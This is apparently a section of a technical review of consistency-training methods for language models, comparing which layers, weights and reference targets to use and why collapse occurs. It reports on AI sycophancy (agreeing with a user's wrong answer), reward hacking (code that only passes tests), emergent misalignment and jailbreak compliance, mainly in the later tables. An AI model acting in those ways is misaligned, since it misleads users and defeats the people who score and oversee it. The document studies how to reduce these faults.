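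LLM-JEPA does not require the two vectors to be equal. *ER-JEPA* (2026), which builds on it, describes a training objective that combines next-word prediction with a loss for predicting the embedding of one text from that of another that expresses the same thing. The two vectors can therefore differ in ways that follow from the form of the text, which suits a description and the code that implements it. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports that LLM-JEPA improved on ordinary fine-tuning with Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models on tasks that include database queries and school mathematics. For two phrasings of one question, this freedom has a drawback, because the predictor can succeed while the vectors, and the answers that follow from them, remain different.

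## Which layers to match and which weights may change

ACT compares the hidden states of two prompts after every layer, though comparing them after one layer seems sufficient. If the states were identical at every position after layer 10, they would also be identical after every later layer, and a loss on those layers would be redundant.

This fails because alignment losses don't match every position. The tokens they leave out go on affecting the others through attention.

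### How the difference comes back

One prompt asks a plain question about Australia's capital, and another puts "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney." before the same question. The loss covers the question's tokens. Suppose training has made their hidden states after layer 10 equal in the two prompts. In layer 11, an attention head at the question mark scores the earlier positions and averages what it reads there, weighted by the scores. The question's tokens get the same scores in both prompts because their states are equal. In the longer prompt, however, the head also scores "Sydney", which the plain prompt lacks, so the average can differ.

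Let $m$ be the head's output for the plain question, $\alpha$ the share of its attention that goes to the added sentence, and $u$ the average of what it reads there. The output for the longer prompt is then

$$
o=(1-\alpha)\,m+\alpha\,u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad o-m=\alpha\,(u-m)
$$

(This ignores that the added sentence moves the question further from the formatting tokens at the start.) The difference is zero only if the head doesn't attend to the added sentence or reads the same thing from it as from the question. Otherwise the two prompts' hidden states at the question mark differ again after layer 11, and layer 12 reads "Sydney" again. Matching layer 10 removes the difference from the first ten layers, but every later layer can add a new one.

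A loss on the final layer alone can make the first token of the answer match across paraphrases. But to write each later token, the model attends to the prompt again in every layer. The heads in layer 5, for example, read the prompt's states from layer 4, which a final-layer loss doesn't constrain. This could be a problem for answers as long as a paragraph, though it hardly matters for one-word answers.

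In a reworded pair, the only matched tokens may be the half-dozen formatting tokens at the end, so every word of the request is unmatched. The model needs those words to answer, so it can't lower the loss by ignoring them. Its attention heads would have to extract the same vector from "Name Australia's capital city." as from "What is the capital of Australia?", and a loss on every layer requires this at every depth. Irpan and colleagues cite research suggesting that early layers represent basic syntax and later ones more complex concepts. If so, matching the early layers may be reasonable for wrapped pairs but not for rewordings.

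### How much a distance can change the answer

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derive an approximate limit on how far a difference in hidden states can shift the output. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states of two prompts at the same layer, with $\Delta h=h_1-h_0$, and let $\pi(y\mid h)$ be the probability of a next token $y$. For a small difference, the change in log-probability is roughly linear:

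$$
\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\;\approx\; g^{\top}\Delta h,\qquad g=\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)
$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$
\big|g^{\top}\Delta h\big|\;\le\;\|g\|\,\|\Delta h\|
$$

For example, if the gradient has length 0.05 and the states are 20 apart, the log-probability changes by at most about 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability. The change may be much smaller, and it is zero to first order if $\Delta h$ is at right angles to the gradient. An alignment loss shrinks $\|\Delta h\|$ regardless of the direction of $\Delta h$, so it also reduces differences that have no effect on the answer.

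A layer passes on one vector per token, so the limit for a whole prompt is the sum $\sum_t\|g_t\|\,\|\Delta h_t\|$. Matching some of the tokens removes only their terms.

Liu and Chu measured both factors, the gradient and the distance, in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates for multiple-choice questions. The templates reword the instruction ("Please answer the following question", "Could you provide a response to the following question") but not the question itself, so these pairs differ less than true rewordings would. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient was smaller in later layers, but the distance grew from almost zero to about 70, and the product of the two rose with depth. Liu and Chu conclude that language models move prompts with the same meaning further apart, whereas ResNet-101, an image classifier, moves pictures of the same class closer together.

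That comparison mixes scaled and unscaled vectors. The researchers scaled the image classifier's vectors to length one before measuring the distances between them. Vectors of length one can be at most 2 apart, so the distance of 70 must come from unscaled hidden states. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth because each layer adds to the residual stream, so two of them can move further apart even as the angle between them shrinks.

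The limit is also a poor guide to the actual change. When Liu and Chu replaced the correct option with a random digit as the token $y$, the limit rose but the measured difference in log-probability fell. They found that, within a model family, models with a lower average limit gave answers that depended less on the template, but no family had more than three models. A linear approximation is least reliable when the states are far apart, as they are in the late layers.

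The measurements are still relevant to ACT, which averages squared distances over layers. If states are ten times further apart in a late layer than in an early one, the late layer contributes a hundred times as much to the loss. But the gradient is smaller in the late layer, so each unit of distance there affects the output less. A loss could correct for this by multiplying each layer's squared distance by that layer's squared gradient norm.

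The distance between hidden states also depends on the kind of change. In Qwen1.5 4B, typing errors in one to three words of an instruction moved the hidden states more than synonyms did, probably because a misspelling breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens. A training set made up mostly of typing errors could therefore have a large alignment loss even if it contained little rewording.

### Overwriting one layer

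Overwriting hidden states shows what matching a layer would achieve if training made the states identical. Liu and Chu ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from a reworded template, and ran the remaining layers. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average gap between the two templates in the log-probability of the correct answer was 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way up the model reduced the gap to 1.66, halfway up to 1.06, and three quarters of the way up to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The same pattern held in all 11 models on all four multiple-choice datasets.

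Replacing the states at every position should have closed the gap completely at any depth. The remaining gap presumably came from positions that still differed, which later layers attended to again. This would also explain why late replacements worked better, since they leave fewer layers to attend to those positions. The trend doesn't show that a loss should concentrate on late layers, because replacing the last token's state after the final layer would close the gap for any two prompts, even unrelated ones.

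Irpan and colleagues also tested patching a single layer in their experiment on wrapped pairs. Without patching, Gemma 2 2B avoided the recommended answer 49% of the time. Patching only layer 20 (of 26) raised this to 65%, and patching every layer raised it to 86%, so layer 20 alone gave 16 of the 37 percentage points gained.

Why it gave no more depends on which positions they overwrote, which is unclear. If they overwrote only the final tokens that both prompts share, layers 21 to 26 could attend to the recommendation again. If they overwrote every position, those layers ran entirely on clean states, and the recommendation couldn't affect the first token of the answer. The shortfall must then come from later answer tokens, which could still attend to the recommendation in the layers below 20. In both cases, matching more layers leaves fewer ways for the recommendation to affect the answer.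 But the experiment tried only one layer in one small model, so we can't tell from it whether a different layer, or a few well-chosen layers, would have worked as well as all 26.

Gautam and colleagues recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on selected questions by patching in a single vector from layer 26 of 34 in an ACT-trained model. Patches at layers 22 to 32 recovered the most, and patches at early layers recovered little, so most of the correction has reached the last token by layer 26. The test doesn't show where the model makes the correction, and a loss on layer 26 alone might not produce it.

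### Which layers to include in the loss

Gautam and colleagues also varied the layers in the training loss. They trained Gemma 3 4B on wrapped questions with MLPCT, which matches feed-forward states, and with AttCT, which matches attention patterns. Before training, the biased reasoning rate was 0.532 in the MLPCT test and 0.517 on the MMLU questions in the AttCT test.

| Layers in the loss | MLPCT: BRR | AttCT: BRR on MMLU | AttCT: BRR on held-out cues |
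|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.070 | 0.005 | 0.0231 |
| Last half | 0.092 | 0.010 | 0.0231 |
| Last quarter | 0.108 | below 0.001 | 0.0210 |

MLPCT did best with all layers, and AttCT did best with the last quarter. The paper interprets the MLPCT result as evidence that the circuits behind sycophancy run through the whole model, and the AttCT result as evidence that the useful signal for attention is near the output. These explanations are hard to reconcile because both results come from the same model and the same kind of prompt.

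The differences may also be too small to be meaningful. In another AttCT run, changing which weights were trainable moved BRR on MMLU from 0.005 to 0.026, which the researchers attributed to variation between batches. The gap of 0.022 between all layers and the last half for MLPCT is about the same size, so it could also be noise. The AttCT scores are all too close to zero to distinguish the settings well.

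A harder test gives somewhat better evidence for matching only the late layers. On 999 model-written sycophancy questions from Anthropic, where 50% means no sycophancy, the rate after AttCT was 76.6% with all layers matched, 73.4% with the last half and 71.4% with the last quarter. A five-point difference on about a thousand questions is probably more than sampling error, but each setting had only one training run.

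Giving layers unequal weights made almost no difference. For MLPCT, BRR was 0.070 with equal weights and 0.072 and 0.074 with two alternatives. The paper calls these exponential and linear decay, but the formulas, $2^{\ell/L}-1$ and $(\ell+1)/L$, increase with depth, so the experiment did not test extra weight on early layers. MLPCT uses cosine distance, which ignores vector length. Weighting could matter more for squared error, where long vectors in late layers can dominate the loss.

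### Residual stream, feed-forward states or attention patterns

The three sites correspond to different parts of the difference $\alpha(u-m)$. AttCT acts on $\alpha$, the share of attention that goes to the added text. If the two attention patterns differ only in that share, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is about $0.35\,\alpha$ for small $\alpha$. AttCT does not directly constrain what the head reads. ACT measures the total difference accumulated in the residual stream, including whatever the feed-forward blocks have computed from it. MLPCT measures the same stream after applying the input matrices of a feed-forward block, so it gives more weight to differences that the block responds to.

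Gautam and colleagues compared the three on five models. With wrapped questions and cues held out from training, BRR changed as follows:

| Model | Before | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.436 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.104 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.267 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.183 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.252 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.309 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.086 |

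MLPCT removed the least bias in every model. ACT and AttCT are too close to rank here, though ACT did better on MMLU questions in four of the five models. Each method also uses its own distance function, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to the site alone.

The choice made a larger difference on jailbreaks. AttCT lowered the share of harmful requests in the ClearHarm test set that Gemma 3 4B fulfilled from 51% to 23%, while MLPCT left it at 52%. But AttCT raised the share for Qwen3 4B from 6% to 27%. Qwen3 4B had refused nearly all of these requests before training, and only 65 of 400 candidate prompts passed the filter for its training set. The same loss can help one model and harm another, so results from ablations on Gemma 3 4B alone may not hold for other models.

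ACT, AttCT and MLPCT change the model in similar ways despite their different targets. At the last prompt token in layer 13 of Gemma 3 4B, the three methods' mean activation shifts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 at the output of attention and 0.79 at the output of the feed-forward block. Training with each method also lowered the other two methods' losses. For wrapped pairs, matching internal states at all may therefore matter more than which of these sites is matched.

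As further evidence that the effect travels through the residual stream, the paper reports an experiment in which the team added a method's shift at one layer and subtracted the resulting change in the residual stream at a later layer. The effect on the answer vanished. By the propagation argument, any shift would give this result. If the addition affects only the last prompt token, as the setup suggests, the subtraction restores every state at the later layer to its original value, so the states in all layers above it must be unchanged too.

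True rewordings give a clearer reason to prefer ACT or MLPCT over AttCT. An attention pattern is a distribution over particular tokens, and the words of the two Australia prompts have no natural one-to-one match. AttCT would therefore need a rule for matching attention to "Name" in one prompt with attention to "What is" in the other. ACT and MLPCT need no such rule, because residual-stream and feed-forward states at the shared formatting tokens have the same number of dimensions whatever words came before.

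### Which weights to train

A loss can cover every layer while training changes only some of the weights. Irpan and colleagues trained only the attention blocks in every run, which they say was to save memory. The restriction also makes sense for wrapped pairs, because attention is what carries information from the added text into the matched positions.

An attention block has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) determine where a head looks, and so determine $\alpha$. The value and output matrices ($W_V$ and $W_O$) determine what it copies from there into the residual stream. Gautam and colleagues trained LoRA additions to different sets of these with MLPCT, again on Gemma 3 4B:

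| Matrices trained | BRR after MLPCT |
|---|---|
| $W_Q$, $W_V$ | 0.070 |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | 0.060 |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_O$ | 0.036 |

They conclude that the model needs full control over the routing of information. But most of the gain came with adding $W_O$, which doesn't affect which positions a head attends to in its own layer. Control over what a head outputs may therefore matter as much as control over where it gets its information. The larger sets of weights also contain more trainable parameters, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since quadrupling the size of the LoRA matrices for AttCT brought no improvement.

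Training all four matrices gave mixed results for AttCT. BRR fell from 0.023 to 0.014 on held-out cues but rose from 0.005 to 0.026 on MMLU. Training all four is a reasonable default for MLPCT on this model, but the evidence supports little beyond that. All these experiments used LoRA, and results could differ when training the full weights.

It is also possible to restrict training by depth. Irpan and colleagues applied ACT to Gemma 2 2B with only the second half of the layers trainable:

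| Trainable layers | Avoids the suggested answer | MMLU accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.0% | 58.6% | 0.612 |
| Last half | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0.600 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two scores. The model was worse at resisting suggestions but slightly better on MMLU, so the overall comparison depends on how much weight each result gets. The 95% intervals for the combined scores, 0.604 to 0.620 and 0.592 to 0.608, overlap slightly.

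This experiment freezes the lower half of the layers but still includes every layer in the loss. The hidden states in the frozen half can't change, so their share of the loss is constant and contributes no gradient. In practice, the loss therefore trains the model to match only the upper layers. By contrast, a loss on only the last half of the layers still sends gradients into the first half, so the lower weights can adapt. The MLPCT and AttCT tests restrict the loss in this second way, so they test something different from this experiment.

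Freezing the early layers might make training on reworded prompts steadier, although it slightly weakened ACT on wrapped pairs. Sadrieh trained models on several phrasings of each task and compared the gradients from each phrasing. For 57% of the trainable weights, at least two phrasings gave gradients with opposite signs, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. The conflict was concentrated in the early layers. These gradients came from ordinary training on correct answers, so the case for freezing depends on whether an alignment loss on rewordings produces similar conflicts.

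### Choosing the most sensitive layer first

A method can search for the layer where the wording does the most damage instead of fixing the layers in advance. CREME, introduced by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, does this for models that write code. It pairs each programming task with an altered version, using 20 kinds of alteration, mostly typing errors and missing or repeated words, with some true rewordings. Sadrieh cites CREME and describes its loss as contrastive, but the loss uses squared error and has no negatives.

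CREME starts from a single pair. It measures how often the model's code passes its tests for the original prompt ($A_{\text{orig}}$) and for the altered one ($A_{\text{alt}}$). Then, for each layer $\ell$ in turn, it overwrites the altered prompt's hidden states with the original's, generates code again and measures the new pass rate $A_\ell$. The layer's score is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

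$$
R_\ell=\frac{A_\ell-A_{\text{alt}}}{A_{\text{orig}}-A_{\text{alt}}}
$$

The layer with the highest score becomes the key layer. CREME then trains only the output matrix of that layer's feed-forward block, for at most 20 steps. The loss pulls the altered prompt's states at the key layer toward the original's, and a smaller term keeps the original's states in place.

The researchers edited the model on one pair at a time and tested it on other prompts with the same kind of alteration. The edit restored an average of 37% of the lost accuracy on the two kinds they examined closely, missing prepositions and a combination of missing and mistyped letters. A LoRA baseline that aligned mean-pooled states from a middle layer restored 26%. CodeLlama 7B's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 22% to 30% for prompts with missing and mistyped letters, compared with 60%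 for the original prompts.

Choosing the layer helped only modestly. When Liu and colleagues edited a random middle layer instead of the key layer, the restored share fell from about 37% to 30%, so about four fifths of the benefit didn't depend on finding the key layer.

The search also may not find the layer where the damage happens. It chose layer 28 or 30 in over 40% of selections for CodeLlama, and it chose layer 17 most often for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Because CREME overwrites every position, an early layer should restore at least as much as a late one, since more of the network then runs on clean states. The preference for late layers may come from how CREME breaks ties. It tests about five generations per layer, so many layers can get the same score, and among those it picks the one where the two prompts' hidden states differ most. Liu and Chu found that raw differences generally grow with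 depth, so this rule favours late layers whatever their role.

The selections also vary a lot. Their standard deviation in CodeLlama is 10.1 layers, compared with 9.2 for a uniform random choice among its 32 layers. Layer numbers from one model are no guide for another, and a number from one prompt pair may not suit the next.

CREME worked least well on rephrased sentences, such as "Given a list of numbers, print the even numbers" in place of "Print even numbers from a list of numbers". It restored 16% of the accuracy lost on these, compared with an average of 30% across all 20 kinds of alteration. The choice of trainable weights may be part of the reason. A feed-forward block processes each position separately, so an edit there can repair the state of a misspelled word at that word's position. When a sentence's words are reordered, the model has to gather the same information from different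 positions, and CREME does not change the attention weights that do this.

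## The reference prompt and the stop-gradient

An alignment loss measures the gap between two hidden states, and training can close the gap by moving either of them. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" to the plain question about Australia's capital but "Sydney" when the user suggests Sydney. Moving the second prompt's hidden states toward the first's should correct the mistake, while the reverse would spread it to the plain question. The choice of reference prompt sets the intended direction, but the actual direction depends on where the target states come from and whether gradients flow through them.

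### What a stop-gradient changes

Take one matched position in one layer, and let $\delta=h_\theta(v)-h_\theta(r)$ be the gap between the variant's state and the reference's. The squared-error loss is $\|\delta\|^2$. Let $J_v$ hold the derivatives of the variant's state with respect to every trainable weight, and let $J_r$ hold those of the reference's state. If both states come from the model in training, the gradient is

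$$
\nabla_\theta\|\delta\|^2=2J_v^{\top}\delta-2J_r^{\top}\delta
$$

The first term moves the variant toward the reference, and the second moves the reference toward the variant. A stop-gradient on the reference removes the second term and leaves $2J_v^{\top}\delta$. The stop-gradient changes the training step but not the value of the loss.

A stop-gradient keeps the reference state constant only while the optimiser computes one step. Both prompts run through the same weights, so a step that moves the variant's state usually moves the reference's too, and the next step starts from a new target.

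A target from a frozen copy of the model stays constant. The ACT formula contains both a frozen copy ($\theta_{\text{init}}$) and a stop-gradient, but the stop-gradient is redundant because the frozen copy's output doesn't depend on the weights being trained.

### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and maps an input $x$ to the state $h(x)=wx$. The reference input is $x=3$, the variant is $x=1$, and $w$ starts at 1, so the states start at 3 and 1.

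Without a stop-gradient, the loss is $(w-3w)^2=4w^2$ and its gradient is $8w$. At a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ goes from 1 to 0.2 to 0.04 and on toward 0. The two states become equal, but so do the states for every other input, which is called collapse.

With a stop-gradient on the current model's reference state, the gradient is $2(w-3w)\cdot 1=-4w$, so $w$ goes from 1 to 1.4 to 1.96. The variant's state grows toward the target, but the target grows three times as fast, so the gap widens and $w$ increases without limit. If the roles are swapped, so that $x=1$ is the reference and $x=3$ is the variant, the gradient is $12w$ and the model collapses despite the stop-gradient.

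With a target frozen at 3, the loss is $(w-3)^2$, which is zero at $w=3$. The variant's state is then 3, but the reference's state has moved to 9. Training has reduced the loss to zero while widening the gap between the two states from 2 to 6.

A second term can pull the reference toward its original value. The loss becomes $(w-3)^2+(3w-3)^2$, which is smallest at $w=1.2$, where the states are 1.2 and 3.6. Because the two terms conflict, the model changes little and the loss falls only from 4 to 3.6.

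### What a second weight changes

The one-weight model exaggerates these problems. Its two states are always in the ratio 3 to 1, so they are equal only when $w=0$. A language model has billions of weights and could in principle discard the wording of a prompt while keeping its meaning.

Two weights are enough to show this. Let the state be $h=am+bs$, where $m$ stands for what a prompt means and $s$ for how it is worded. Both phrasings have $m=2$, the reference has $s=1$ and the variant has $s=-1$. Both weights start at 1, so the states again start at 3 and 1. Training with small gradient steps gives these final states:

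| Target | One weight: variant, reference | Two weights: variant, reference |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, no stop-gradient | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Current model, stop-gradient | Grow without limit | 6, 6 |
| Frozen at 3 | 3, 9 | 3, 4.2 |
| Frozen at 3, reference held at 3 | 1.2, 3.6 | 3, 3 |

Without a stop-gradient, training now shrinks $b$ to zero and leaves $a$ unchanged, so prompts with different meanings keep different states. With a stop-gradient on the current model, the two states also become equal, but at 6, a value unrelated to either prompt's original state. Swapping the prompts' roles would move both to −2. Only the frozen target with the reference held in place moves the variant to the reference's original state and keeps the reference there.

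Real models probably fall between these examples. They don't have separate weights for meaning and wording, and small LoRA matrices limit the changes training can make. The examples show which outcomes a loss permits, but experiments are needed to measure how often the bad ones occur.

A frozen target rules out complete collapse, in which every training prompt gets the same state. If the stored states for questions about Australia and Austria differ, no single state can match both, so the loss stays positive. But the reference prompt's own state can still drift during training. Shah and colleagues hold the hidden states of ordinary harmless prompts in place, but those prompts don't include the harmful requests that serve as references. For jailbreaks the drift could be harmless if, for example, the model only refuses the plain request more firmly, but for paraphrases it could leave the two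 phrasings of a question as far apart as before. It is therefore worth measuring the gap between them in the trained model as well as the loss.

### Collapse in image models

The best-known evidence on stop-gradients and collapse comes from image recognition. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, which trains a network without labels to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. One copy's vector passes through a small extra network, the predictor, and a stop-gradient applies to the other copy's vector. The loss falls as the angle between the predictor's output and the other copy's vector shrinks.

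Chen and He then tested how well the vectors sorted pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Accuracy was 67.7% with the stop-gradient and 0.1% without it, which is the rate for random guessing. A diverging loss could also reduce accuracy to chance, so they examined the vectors themselves. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its lowest possible value and the vectors for all pictures became the same.

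The stop-gradient wasn't sufficient, however. When Chen and He removed the predictor and kept the stop-gradient, accuracy was again 0.1%. Their explanation applies to a symmetric loss, in which each copy serves as the target for the other. For squared error, it looks like this, with sg as the stop-gradient:

$$
\nabla_\theta\Big[\tfrac12\|h_\theta(v)-\mathrm{sg}(h_\theta(r))\|^2+\tfrac12\|h_\theta(r)-\mathrm{sg}(h_\theta(v))\|^2\Big]=J_v^{\top}\delta-J_r^{\top}\delta
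$$

This is exactly half the gradient of the loss with no stop-gradient. The one-sided version, with a fixed choice of target, also failed without the predictor.

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, proved a related result for linear networks. Without a stop-gradient, all the weights shrink to zero, under a condition that keeps the pull toward zero from fading. The same happens with a stop-gradient but no predictor. In the one-weight model, $w$ grew with a stop-gradient and no predictor because the larger input was always the reference. In the linear networks, both inputs are random alterations of the same data point, so neither is systematically larger. If the two inputs of the one-weight model alternated as the reference, the gradients $-4w$ and $12w$ would average $4w$, and $w$ would shrink as in the theorem.

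It is less obvious why the predictor helps. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) attributes the benefit to a part of the gradient that counteracts the component shared by the outputs for all pictures. In a variant of SimSiam that collapses, the corresponding part of the gradient strengthens this component.

ACT, MLPCT and AttCT have no predictor, so SimSiam's success doesn't show that a stop-gradient alone would prevent collapse in these methods. They guard against collapse with a frozen reference, while contrastive losses use negatives. But the image networks started from random weights, whereas alignment training starts from a working language model and is usually brief, so it may end long before any collapse.

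A slowly updated target is a compromise between a frozen one and a current one. BYOL, an image method that predates SimSiam, keeps a second copy of the network whose weights move a small fraction of the way toward the trained weights at each step, typically 0.4%. In tests by Tian and colleagues on STL-10, an image-recognition dataset, the slow copy raised accuracy from 72.9% to 74.5% with a one-layer predictor and from 66.0% to 78.9% with a two-layer predictor. The benefit depends heavily on the predictor, so these results are hard to apply to language-model losses that have none. In the one-weight model, a slow target delays the unlimited growth but doesn't prevent it, because the target still follows $w$.

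### Targets in language-model training

Irpan et al. and Shah et al. both compute the target with the model's initial weights. Shah et al. store it in advance, so each training step needs only one pass through the model, on the variant.

Gautam and colleagues switch off the LoRA matrices for the clean prompt in MLPCT and AttCT, which requires an extra pass at each step but no stored states. This is equivalent to using a frozen initial model as long as training changes only those matrices. If the initial model already includes a LoRA adapter from earlier fine-tuning and the code switches off both adapters, the target comes instead from the model as it was before that fine-tuning.

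Africa and Mani appear to use a target that changes as the model trains. Their appendix describes running the clean prompt through the model at each step and detaching its hidden states, which amounts to a stop-gradient. It doesn't mention using a frozen copy or switching off the adapter. Their version of BCT similarly matches the output probabilities that the model currently gives on the clean prompt, instead of training on a stored answer.

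If that description is complete, their ACT has the kind of target that ran away in the one-weight example. The effect may be small, since they used a low learning rate ($10^{-5}$), made three passes over the data and capped the size of each gradient. The possible difference in targets is still a reason not to treat their ACT results and those of Irpan and colleagues as tests of the same loss.

### When neither phrasing is the clean one

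Unlike a wrapped pair, two rewordings of a question have no natural reference prompt. The simplest rule is to use as the reference whichever wording the dataset contains.

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right on both phrasings, 10% right only on the reference, 10% right only on the variant and 20% wrong on both. Its accuracy is 70% on each phrasing. If training made the model answer every variant as it answers the reference, accuracy would still be 70% on each, but the share of questions right on both would rise from 60% to 70%. The model would lose the 10% that it had got right only on the variant. Choosing the better phrasing separately for each question would give 80%, but that requires knowing the correct answers.

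Fixing one template as the reference for a whole dataset is wasteful because Sadrieh found that a single template was rarely the best for all examples. A majority vote across phrasings doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it barely changed GPT-4.1's accuracy in tests by Faghih and colleagues.

Symmetric matching avoids the choice by letting both phrasings move. Without a stop-gradient, it amounts to pulling both states toward their midpoint $m=\tfrac12\big(h_\theta(v)+h_\theta(r)\big)$, since

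$$
\|h_\theta(v)-h_\theta(r)\|^2=2\|h_\theta(v)-m\|^2+2\|h_\theta(r)-m\|^2
$$

The midpoint moves with the model, so nothing ties it to the original behaviour, and collapse is possible again.

Freezing the targets of a symmetric loss creates a different problem. If the variant's target is the reference's original state and vice versa, the model can reach zero loss by swapping the two states. In the two-weight example, training would change $b$ from 1 to −1, which would swap the states from 1 and 3 to 3 and 1 and leave the gap between them as large as before.

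Using the same frozen target for both phrasings prevents the exchange. In the two-weight example, averaging their original states gives a target of 2, and training moves both prompts to that value. The method extends to any number of phrasings. However, an average of hidden states may not correspond to any sensible behaviour. If the model answers "Canberra" to one phrasing and "Sydney" to the other, the average could favour neither answer.

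*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work that uses no reference phrasing. The researchers sorted pairs of paraphrases by whether the model's predictions agreed. For each attention and feed-forward component, they took the average output over the agreeing pairs, subtracted the average over all pairs, and added the difference to that component's output. This shifts the model's states toward those typical of consistent answers. But it applies the same correction to every prompt, and the agreeing pairs can include questions the model gets wrong in both phrasings.

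### Collapse under a symmetric loss

A medical model gives a direct example of collapse on reworded pairs, although the loss acts on outputs rather than hidden states. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied MedGemma 4B, which answers questions about medical images. They used yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, worded in different ways, such as "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?" On 158 test questions, the untrained model's answer flipped between phrasings 14.6% of the time.

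Their consistency loss is symmetric. With $p$ and $p'$ as the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for the two phrasings, it averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, in both directions:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=\tfrac12\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p')+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p)\big]
$$

When the model was trained on this loss alone, it was answering "Yes" to every question before the first pass through the data ended. Its answers were almost perfectly consistent, but its accuracy fell to chance.

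Sadanandan and Behzadan then added a cross-entropy term that rewards the correct answer on both phrasings, with the same weight as the consistency term. The model no longer collapsed. After training on 500 pairs, the flip rate was 4.4%, and accuracy was 82.3% compared with 84.2% before, a difference within sampling error. The average difference between phrasings in the log-odds of "Yes" fell from 1.63 to 0.33. On 250 questions from a Spanish X-ray collection held out of training, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8%. In preliminary runs, a smaller weight on accuracy risked partial collapse, and a larger one reduced the gain in consistency.

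A frozen target also prevents a constant output from minimising the loss and requires no correct answers, so collapse is not, as they claim, a fundamental limitation of consistency losses without supervision. Their setting was also unusually prone to collapse. With only two possible answers, the loss depends on a single number per prompt, the log-odds of "Yes", so it is closer to the one-weight model than to matching vectors with thousands of entries. Still, a capable pretrained model collapsed within 500 examples, so starting from a good model is not enough to prevent collapse.

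### Faults in the reference

Even a loss that works perfectly passes on whatever is wrong with the reference. Africa and Mani tested this by giving open models a known fault, applying consistency training and measuring the fault again. The faults were:

- Reward hacking: exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that only passes the tests.
- Emergent misalignment: harmful behaviour on many topics after fine-tuning on risky financial advice.
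- A spurious correlation: rating restaurant reviews as positive because they mention "ambiance".
- Sycophancy: confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They ran seven methods on seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, 602 runs in all. Five of the methods fine-tune the model on answers that it has itself generated, usually after selecting or revising them. The other two are ACT and BCT, with 20 runs per fault on models of up to 20 billion parameters:

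| Fault | Average rate before | ACT: runs that reduced it | ACT: mean change | BCT: runs that reduced it | BCT: mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 100% | −55.2 points | 95% | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 95% | −17.2 points | 95% | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 30% | +9.5 points | 70% | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 10% | +18.8 points | 35% | +10.0 points |

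The rates before training are averages over all the faulty models, so they aren't exact baselines for these runs. ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs, the opposite of what Irpan and colleagues found. Across all seven methods, only 25% of runs reduced sycophancy.

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training removes erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. In their comparison, the training answers that an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model gave to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's answers to two versions of a prompt. The pattern also changed with model size, as reward hacking never fell in ten runs on 70-billion-parameter models with the five self-generated-answer methods, and rose by 23 points on average.

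They attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. Ordinary models are rarely sycophantic on clean prompts, but theirs were sycophantic from the start, so the reference answers were often sycophantic too. This explanation fits ACT poorly. In their sample pair for sycophancy, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 in the clean prompt. In the variant, the user believes the answer is 14 and asks whether that is right. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so training the model to copy its behaviour on that prompt should lead it to work out 7 and correct the user.

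Damage to the models could account for part of the result. One table in the appendix gives average MMLU scores of 28.2% after ACT and 25.7% after BCT, where guessing gives 25%, compared with over 52% after each of the other methods. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the scores were 5.0% and 1.5%, so low that many responses probably contained no readable answer. A model that damaged can't hack a reward or correct a user's arithmetic, and the judge that scored sycophancy could only choose between "agreed" and "corrected". The size of the damage is uncertain, though, because another table in the appendix gives Mistral 7B an average MMLU score of 24.9% across runs, which is incompatible with the high averages for the other methods.

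The other five methods give firmer support for the claim that consistency training can strengthen a fault. Sycophancy rose by 4 to 8 points on average with four of them and fell by 1.7 with the fifth, though results varied widely between runs. The effect also depended on earlier training. Averaged over the five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Most applications of an alignment loss to paraphrases would start from an instruction-tuned model.

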